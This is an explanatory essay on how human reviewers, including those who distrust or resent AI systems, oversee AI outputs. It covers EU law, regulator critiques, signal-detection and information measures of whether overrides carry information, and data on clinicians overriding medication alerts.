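# Human oversight of AI by people who distrust it

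## What is a human reviewer supposed to add to an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is review of its outputs by a person who has the authority to change or stop them. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and social media companies practise it, and European Union law will soon require it for many uses. AI systems make mistakes, and a competent person who checks an output before it takes effect should catch some of them. This assumes that reviewers are willing to work with the system, but many are not. Some think the system is inaccurate or its purpose is wrong. Others do not dispute its accuracy but resent the managers who imposed it. Researchers in medicine, criminal justice and psychology have studied how such people use the power to overrule a machine, and their findings differ.

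*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical example from radiology, a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability, and a radiologist reviews the result. Suppose it marks a bright spot near the skull and gives an 85% probability of a bleed. The radiologist can approve the output and report a bleed, override it and report a clear scan, or investigate first by opening last year's scan or ringing the emergency department. Investigation takes minutes that a bleeding patient may not have, but it is the only option that brings in anything the radiologist did not already know. Approving the output sends the patient towards unnecessary treatment if the spot is an old calcification, while overriding it leaves a bleed untreated if the spot is blood.

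A radiologist can supply facts that the system never received, such as that the patient fell downstairs last night or had the same bright spot two years ago. The radiologist may also correct the system's reading of the image, for instance if it mistook the blur of a moving head for blood. Finally, the radiologist signs the report, because someone has to answer for it, give the patient reasons and face the hospital's questions if it was wrong. A radiologist who signs every report unread still takes on that responsibility but adds no facts and corrects no errors.

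Correcting a good system is harder than it looks. In *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, an imaginary tool called DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the doctors who review it manage 80%. Take 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and suppose that the doctor's errors are independent of DocBot's. The two will disagree in 26 cases, with DocBot right in 18 and the doctor right in 8. A doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, while one who never overrides it adds nothing. To do better than DocBot alone, the doctor's overrides have to include more cases from the 8 than from the 18, and the doctor can't tell which are which from the disagreement alone. The errors probably aren't independent either, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, which shrinks the 8. Knowledge that only the doctor has, such as the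 fall downstairs, enlarges it again.

### Distrust, resentment and reliance

Trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defines it roughly as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Distrust is the reviewer's belief that the system is unreliable or does not serve the right ends. Reliance is what the reviewer does with an output, and it often doesn't match how much the reviewer trusts the system. A radiologist who thinks a haemorrhage-detection tool is poor may approve its flags anyway because forty scans are waiting, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may check every one.

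Resentment is hostility to the system or to those who imposed it. Unlike distrust, it does not depend on how accurate the reviewer thinks the system is. A radiologist may accept that the tool finds bleeds well and still hate it, because the hospital bought it and then left two posts unfilled. Writers on the subject often confuse the two attitudes, but they need different remedies. Better evidence of accuracy might persuade a reviewer who distrusts the system, but it would not help with a resentful reviewer who already believes the system is accurate.

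Rubber-stamping means approving nearly all outputs, at about the same rate whether they are right or wrong. Blanket override means rejecting most outputs, again at about the same rate whether they are right or wrong. Selective override, which every oversight rule is meant to produce, means rejecting wrong outputs clearly more often than right ones. A selective reviewer's rejection is therefore some evidence that the system erred, unlike a blanket overrider's.

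Researchers on automation described these failures well before modern AI. In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished the misuse of automation from its disuse. They used "misuse" to mean over-reliance rather than sabotage, as when an operator follows the machine when it is wrong or stops monitoring it. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they attributed largely to false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without proper regard for the people left doing the rest of it. Abuse has received less attention than the other two, though it describes fairly well the conditions in which resentment grows.

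Later writers named the tendencies behind misuse and disuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. A radiologist may report a bleed because the tool flagged one, or miss a bleed because the tool flagged nothing. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A reviewer who rightly rejects a bad system's advice is not averse to algorithms in this sense, but nobody can tell the two kinds of reviewer apart from the number of rejections alone.

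### What European law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its high-risk systems include some used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or market them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

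Under paragraph 4(b), reviewers must be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the drafters call "automation bias". Article 14 also gives reviewers the power to reject an output, but it contains no warning about rejecting too many. A lawyer could perhaps infer one from other parts of the text. The stated aim is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a radiologist who dismisses a correct haemorrhage flag creates such a risk. A reviewer who properly understands the system's capacities as well as its limitations should also reject fewer sound outputs.

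The rule has drawn criticism even for how it handles that error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual but cannot give a hospital's radiologists more time per scan. The In-Mind article calls the way such regulations mandate oversight "at best, empirically naïve".

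Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A hiring tool would normally belong to the first group and the haemorrhage tool, as a medical device, to the second. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

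The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already contains a right to human intervention. As the Irish Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or otherwise significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are made with explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. An organisation that relies on consent or contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore provides a human reviewer for an individual with a complaint, whereas the AI Act requires one to reduce risk in general, so the reviewer's duty to answer for the decision matters most under the GDPR.

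This right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation that puts a clerk between the algorithm and the applicant can argue that it no longer applies. That argument has little substance if the clerk only rubber-stamps the algorithm's output. The European Commission has also proposed changes to this part of the GDPR, in a companion to its AI amendments. White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that lawmakers had split the two proposals and had not passed this one. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, the body of member state governments, that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of the right. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance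 on Digital Omnibus*. Talks with the European Parliament were to follow, and the right remains unchanged until they end.

### Twelve assumptions about reviewers

Both laws assume that a human reviewer can do the job. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, disputes this. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) sets out twelve common assumptions that the regulator considers flawed.

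People assume that an AI system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. The second assumption fails when the system doesn't detect that a case is unusual. For example, Babylon Health's symptom-checking chatbot sometimes missed signs of a heart attack and continued giving advice.

Seven of the assumptions concern how people and systems work together. One is that automation does not change human judgement. But in a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. A related assumption is that a decision is not automated if a human has the final say. Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody, but observers reported that risk scores from an algorithm called HART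 still guided their decisions. The Supervisor considers a process effectively automated when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

Other assumptions in this group are that reviewers have real authority and workable means of using it. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could in principle change the category. In practice, they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office might distrust the algorithm completely and still leave every category unchanged.

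Many people also assume that explanations help. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and asked them to choose antidepressants, in some cases with a machine's recommendation. Wrong recommendations that came with limited but easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. The remaining two assumptions are that a human and a machine together outperform either alone, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The TechDispatch illustrates the second with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments in a number of cases while its makers counted on oncologists to notice.

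The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have what the Supervisor calls "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risk with everyone's interests in view. Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly received scores for the risk of partner violence without enough training to interpret them. The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff could have stopped wrongful debt notices, but many sent them on without proper review because management set volume targets.

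These cases illustrate the assumptions but do not measure how often they fail. Nearly all of them concern a wrong output that a person let through. One passage warns that people who struggle to interpret or trust a system may over-rely on it "or, conversely," hesitate to override its flawed recommendations. Despite the word "conversely", both errors leave the flawed recommendation in place. The document hardly discusses reviewers who reject good recommendations, although it quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues (2023) that human slowness and bias can spoil what an algorithm does well. European regulators seem to have thought much more about reviewers who trust AI too readily than about those who are hostile to it.

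### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from various countries and found that they relied on people to perform functions that, on the available evidence, people mostly cannot perform, because they are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and deciding when to override it. If so, an oversight rule offers little protection, but an agency can still use it to justify adopting an algorithm too flawed to run on its own, on the ground that a person will check it. When the algorithm does damage, that person gets the blame. Madeleine Elish, whose work the TechDispatch quotes, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash.

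Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before adopting it. The public would be able to examine that case before approval.

Psychological research partly supports the charge of excuse-making. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. Patients may trust DocBot's diagnoses more because a doctor approves them, even if the doctor never changes one.

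In reply, Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four necessary conditions for oversight to work, which the TechDispatch adopts. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the information required to judge the output, the agency to override it when appropriate, and fitting intentions. On this view, oversight failed in Robodebt and the Polish employment offices because it was set up badly, so these cases do not show that oversight itself is hopeless.

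Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of what "works" could mean, which they consider increasingly demanding. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone. Only the description of synergy counts harm done by the reviewer as well as by the machine. The ordering is open to doubt, since people are notoriously bad at sudden handovers, as the Uber case suggests. Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight can extend beyond the single case. Developers can look at outputs over weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers can force them to. A radiologist's overrides might inform that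 slower kind of oversight if they carry some information about where the tool goes wrong.

This answers Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, at least to the extent that the claim was a general one, but it leaves the charge about excuses largely unanswered. A list of conditions restrains an agency only if someone checks that the conditions hold, and Article 14 does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors in practice. Still, the two sides are closer than they may seem. The TechDispatch warns against treating oversight as a safety net for defective algorithms. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, and they list as an open question what should happen where effective oversight is impossible. Green's answer is that the agency should not deploy the system, and it is hard to see a better one for systems whose errors do serious harm.

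None of the four conditions mentions trust. The closest is fitting intentions, which a distrustful reviewer can clearly have. A welfare officer who believes a debt-matching system is unjust, and therefore checks each notice against the claimant's payslips, fits the role better than a colleague who is comfortable with the system and working to a quota. It is harder to say whether a resentful officer fits the role. An officer who despises the system may take more care over the claimant, or may reject every notice to spite the managers who bought it. An officer who rejects every notice can have all the authority and information the framework requires, but the rejections don't show which notices were wrong.

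## How can you tell whether a reviewer's decisions carry information?

Oversight is informative if knowing the reviewer's decision changes the probability that the output was wrong. The override rate, the share of outputs the reviewer rejects, is the easiest thing to count, but it can't establish this because it combines rejections of wrong outputs with rejections of right ones. A low rate looks like rubber-stamping, and a high one looks like vigilance or obstruction, depending on what the observer thinks of the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends reading such rates alongside reviews of individual cases.

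Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of them wrong, and three people each review every output. Reviewer A thinks the system is unreliable and overrides 90% of its outputs, right and wrong alike. Reviewer B wants to finish quickly and overrides 2%, also right and wrong alike. Reviewer C overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

| Reviewer A | Overridden | Approved | Total |
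|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| AI right | 810 | 90 | 900 |

| Reviewer B | Overridden | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| AI right | 18 | 882 | 900 |

| Reviewer C | Overridden | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| AI right | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Before review, an output has a 10% chance of being wrong. Of the outputs that A rejected, 10% were wrong (90 of 900), and so were 10% of those A approved (10 of 100). The rate was also 10% for the outputs B rejected (2 of 20) and those B approved (98 of 980). Learning that A or B rejected an output therefore doesn't change the chance that it was wrong. When C rejects an output, that chance rises to 57% (60 of 105), and when C approves one, it falls to about 4.5% (40 of 895).

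Reviewers A and B are equally uninformative, but A does much more harm. If an override reverses the decision, A corrects 90 errors and creates 810 new ones, leaving 820. B leaves 116 and C leaves 85, compared with 100 for the AI without a reviewer. If an override only sends the case to a colleague, A instead wastes a lot of the colleague's time.

A reviewer's override rate is much more useful alongside the share of planted faults the reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends measuring that share and suggests comparing the override rate with the system's known error rate. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. That seems right, and the comparison would also make both A and B look suspicious. But a reviewer who rejected every tenth output unread would match the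 10% error rate and leave 180 errors. Using both figures and the 10% error rate, we can calculate that C, who overrides 10.5% of outputs and catches 60% of errors, rejects 5% of the right outputs.

### Measures of information

The simplest measures come straight from the rows of the tables:

catch rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs

false-override rate = right outputs overridden ÷ all right outputs

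A reviewer is uninformative when the two are equal. The probability that an overridden output was wrong follows from the catch rate:

P(wrong, given an override) = error rate × catch rate ÷ override rate

For C this is 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.105, or 57%. For A and B the catch rate equals the override rate, so the two cancel and leave the 10% error rate.

Neither rate is enough alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test of how well people work with an AI assistant rewards suspicion if it scores only caught errors. On catch rate alone, A's 90% beats C's 60%. The paper recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring people on leaving those alone.

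Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one number. It is a standard account of how an observer picks a signal out of noise, and Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a task of this kind, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong. The theory supposes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Impressions from right outputs form one bell curve and impressions from wrong outputs form another, further along, and the reviewer overrides whenever the impression passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

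d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For C, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. A and B each have a d′ of 0. If shown one wrong and one right output side by side, C would pick out the wrong one about 91% of the time, while A and B would be guessing.

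Mutual information is the average amount by which the reviewer's decision reduces uncertainty about whether the output was wrong. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the mutual information is

I = H(error rate) − [share overridden × H(wrong share of overridden) + share approved × H(wrong share of approved)]

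At a 10% error rate, there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether an output is right, because "right" is already a good guess. C's decisions reduce this to 0.34 bits on average, so they convey about 0.13 bits, a little over a quarter of the original uncertainty. A's and B's decisions convey nothing. Mutual information doesn't require the bell curves, but it depends on the error rate, so the same reviewer would get a different figure on a better system. It also doesn't depend on direction, so a saboteur who approved every wrong output and overrode every right one would score the full 0.47 bits while getting all 1,000 cases wrong.

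These measures differ from a measure of influence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines a person's share of responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty in the final action that remains once the machine's contribution is known. If only the machine's output is known, and it is "yes" half the time, the share is about 0.47 for A and 0.48 for C. Both have a lot of influence over the outcome, since nobody can predict exactly what either will do from the machine's output alone, but only C's influence is related to errors.

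### Sensitivity and the inclination to say no

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate two things that an override rate mixes up. Sensitivity, which d′ measures, is how well a person detects errors. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given the same evidence, and its usual measure is the criterion:

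criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)]

A reviewer with a negative criterion tends to override, and one with a positive criterion tends to approve. A and B both have zero sensitivity, but they lean in opposite directions.

Distrust could in principle affect either. A hypothetical fourth reviewer, D, distinguishes right from wrong outputs as well as C does but trusts the system less, and so overrides on weaker evidence. D catches 83% of wrong outputs and also rejects 17% of right ones.

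| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 2% | 60% | 83% |
| False-override rate | 90% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Overridden outputs that were wrong | 10% | 10% | 57% | 35% |
| Approved outputs that were wrong | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| d′ | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Criterion | −1.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Final errors | 820 | 116 | 85 | 170 |

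D's decisions are as informative as C's, but they leave 170 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone. The TechDispatch from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By a simple count of errors, D's review fails that test. Because the AI produces nine right outputs for every wrong one, review reduces the number of errors only if the catch rate is more than nine times the false-override rate. The ratio is twelve for C and just under five for D.

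A plain count treats every error as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. Peh and colleagues give the formula for the threshold that does best once costs come in:

β* = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

Here β* is how many times more likely the reviewer's evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is right for an override to be worthwhile. V_CR and V_H are the values of leaving a right output alone and of catching a wrong one, while C_FA and C_M are the losses from a false override and from a missed error. With equal stakes, β* in the example is 9, so D, whose threshold is 1, is much too suspicious. If the loss from a missed error is nine times the loss from a false override, and the two values are zero, β* falls to 1 and D's threshold is ideal. Counting each false override as one unit, the total loss is then 306 with D's review, 405 with C's and 900 with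 no review.

A's and B's reviews also cost exactly 900 at those stakes. Rejecting outputs regardless of whether they are correct starts to help only at the point where reversing every output would work just as well. So A's behaviour might be defensible for a system that nobody should be using, but even then a rule would work as well as a reviewer.

A reviewer's inclination can shift without any change in sensitivity, and an accuracy score may miss the shift. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some got an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, which measures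 inclination, fell from a baseline of 1.16 by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with an explained one. People who got recommendations therefore needed less evidence to declare a theme present. The criterion did not shift significantly for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation. Task knowledge raised sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. A "hit" in this experiment was a correctly spotted theme rather than a caught AI error, so the result concerns how people judged the task and bears only indirectly on how they oversee AI.

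Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar distinction in terms of payoffs. They look only at cases where the person's initial judgement differs from the AI's, and define reliance as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who must go with the AI in the same share of cases. "Reliance loss" is the payoff the ideal decision-maker loses because of that constraint, and "discrimination loss" is the further payoff the real person loses by following the AI in the wrong cases.

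The two losses can differ greatly. In the DocBot example, the tool was right in 18 of its 26 disagreements with the doctor. If the evidence would let an ideal judge pick out the other 8, a doctor who overrode DocBot in 8 disagreements picked at random would have the ideal number of overrides and no reliance loss. But the final answer would be right in only about 15 of the 26, and overall accuracy would be about 87%, below the 90% that DocBot achieves alone. Advice to trust DocBot more or less would not address this doctor's problem, which is telling which answers to override.

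### Information that changes nothing

A reviewer can also be informative without being useful. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that a reviewer's knowledge has value for a decision only if it could move the best estimate across the threshold where the best action changes. If doctors should treat a condition only when its probability exceeds 83%, a radiologist who raises the estimate from 20% to 60% gives them a lot of information but doesn't change whether they should treat.

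They tested this with an AI classifier and five radiologists, who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. On average, adding a radiologist's reading substantially improved the prediction. With the treatment threshold at 50%, the radiologist's reading had an estimated decision value of zero in about 11% of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. They then gave unnecessary treatment a heavier penalty, which raised the threshold to 83% but didn't change what the radiologists knew. The share of those cases with no decision value rose to 97%, and 18 of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition had no decision value in any case.

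This calculation assumes that someone combines the radiologist's reading with the model's estimate correctly, so it gives the most that a reviewer's information could be worth. A reviewer with power over the model's decision may instead override it on weak evidence, which is how D does harm.

A reviewer may also know only what a better algorithm could have worked out from the same data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether a person has expertise that no algorithm could replicate from the data it has. When applied to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, the test gave strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from the standard risk score. The paper treats passing the test as necessary for a person and an algorithm to do better together, but leaves open whether they will.

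Reviewers' decisions often carry little information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which includes a task with images of faces, reports that AI predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value and unaided human decisions about 15%. The decisions of people who had seen the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, so they left out much of the information in those predictions.

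### What the measures need

All of these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) had unusually good data on this because child-welfare call workers had sometimes seen a miscalculated risk score, which could be compared with the proper one. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose proper score was higher and only around 30% of the rest. They were overriding the score selectively on real cases, which the overall screening rate would not have shown. Even here, a score counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one, which does not establish whether a child was in danger.

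Most organisations have less evidence. Courts, for instance, learn whether a defendant reoffends on release only if a judge releases the defendant. Seeded test cases, which are items with known answers placed in the queue, can provide some of the missing evidence. Shah and colleagues used the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, which is a sensible workaround but counts against a radiologist who alone spots a faint sign of disease. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take considerable resources in each setting. A checklist can confirm that C has an override button, but it can't distinguish C from A.

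The number of cases also matters, and wrong outputs are the first to run short because a decent system produces few of them. If C reviews 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and catches 6, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 26% to 88%. If C catches 60 out of 100 wrong outputs, the interval is about 50% to 70%. Small samples can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds 0.5 to the count of overrides and 1 to the total, but it can make a reviewer look slightly discerning when they aren't. For example, if B catches none of 10 wrong outputs and rejects 2 of 90 right ones, the corrected d′ is about 0.2. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity across several tests.

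Pooling cases to get a larger sample can hide a reviewer's failure to check some kinds of case properly. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, describes a manager who looks properly at candidates an algorithm has marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. Such a manager might have a respectable catch rate overall and still miss nearly every good candidate marked red. An auditor would have to calculate the rates separately for green and red, with fewer cases in each group.

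People also need to agree on what counts as a wrong output, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, and note that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before unfairness can be detected. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring tool that comes with minimum selection rates for minority groups, and asks whether a reviewer at the company using it is bound by the provider's standard. A reviewer with a stricter standard would reject outputs that the provider counts as right, and would appear to be making false overrides.

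Errors also come in degrees. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied 450 people who had to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German criminal law. The researchers planted several kinds of error in the AI's advice, including closely related provisions, overly broad ones and irrelevant ones, and measured how far each person's final choice was from the correct provision. Someone who replaces an irrelevant provision with one that is closer but still wrong has caught an error without reaching the right answer. A two-by-two table records that they caught the error, but not which provision they chose instead.

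### Reviewers with other goals

A reviewer may be pursuing a sensible goal that the auditor isn't measuring. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined 1,243 alerts that advised primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them. The most common reason was that they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, and others intended to review the chart or talk to the patient first. One doctor commented that the patient's blood pressure at home was excellent.

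Suppose an auditor marks an alert as right whenever the patient meets the guideline's criteria. Doctors who override because a reading needs repeating, or because the patient refuses the drug, may do so equally often whether the alert was right or wrong by that standard. Their catch rate and false-override rate would then be equal and their d′ would be zero, even though each decision about a patient was sound. In the trial, patients received the recommended kind of treatment in 49.9% of cases where doctors saw the alerts and in 34.6% of cases in a comparison group whose doctors never saw them, so the doctors who saw the alerts seem to have absorbed advice they had formally rejected.

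The other goal may be less benign. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Their decisions would carry little information about which recommendations were unfair, though they might carry plenty about which were unprofitable. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether a reviewer is careless or is carefully pursuing a different goal.

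The reasons reviewers give are often worthless, though asking for them is the obvious remedy and the ICO, in its *Human review* guidance, expects organisations to log them with each override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers millions of overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that somebody overrode the alert. Of the 13,461 reasons that staff typed in, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC".

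Reviewers can also give a respectable reason for a bad decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts and classified 158 as inappropriate because the combination put the patient at risk. The doctors' three most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended, that they would adjust the dose as recommended, and that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Only 116 of the 496 overrides had another reason or none, so at least 42 of the inappropriate ones had one of those three.

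Doctors often have to give a reason before the software lets them continue, which encourages them to pick any reason that closes the box. Some of the comments that Samal and colleagues collected were more helpful, such as a note that the patient had reacted to the recommended type of drug with angioedema, a dangerous swelling. An auditor can look that up in the patient's record. An auditor can also check a promise to repeat a blood pressure measurement, since the record should contain a second reading if the doctor took one.

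## Why do clinicians override most medication alerts?

Prescribing software has probably produced more data on overrides than any other system, because it logs each warning and what the doctor did next. Most of this software applies fixed rules about drugs and uses no machine learning. It also reverses the arrangement in the radiology example, since the doctor makes a decision first, the software shows a warning, and the doctor decides whether the warning is valid. But the doctor still has to judge whether an output is right for a particular patient. An alert is a wrong output if it warns of a danger the patient doesn't face, and dismissing an alert about a real danger is a false override.

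When a doctor prescribes tramadol for back pain to a patient taking citalopram, an antidepressant, prescribing software can warn that the drugs interact. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes how such alerts worked in 36 Boston-area practices. The software checked each new prescription against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 rules on drug interactions. If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor had to either cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a short menu. Alerts about lesser interactions appeared without interrupting the doctor.

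Citalopram with tramadol fell into the middle group. Together they can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous overstimulation of the nervous system. A doctor can put the order through by choosing "patient has already tolerated combination", whether they know that the patient took both drugs last year without trouble or haven't read the alert.

### How often doctors override

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The paper is a preprint whose review period closed in January 2026, and no journal version seems to have followed. Rates in individual studies ran from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the interval around the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. The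 share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate varied even more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five studies assessed what happened to patients.

Some of this variation comes from how researchers count overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The team's earlier study had found an override rate of 61.9% using the software's log, which recorded an alert as heeded if the doctor changed the order. When the team read patients' records, they found that many doctors had deleted the order and then entered the same one again. They counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, and the rate was 92.9%. The new counting method doesn't explain the whole rise, because the 2022 study also selected 20 alerts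 that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had switched to a different set of rules.

Alerts can be useful even if doctors override four in five of them, because the fifth may prevent a bad prescription. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported some improvement in prescribing. Doctors may also take in advice they formally reject, as they seem to have done in the blood pressure trial by Samal and colleagues. The evidence that alerts make patients healthier is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which covers literature up to the end of 2024, found eight eligible studies that compared care with and without interaction checking, and describes the effect on patient outcomes as unproven.

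### Why a high override rate can be sensible

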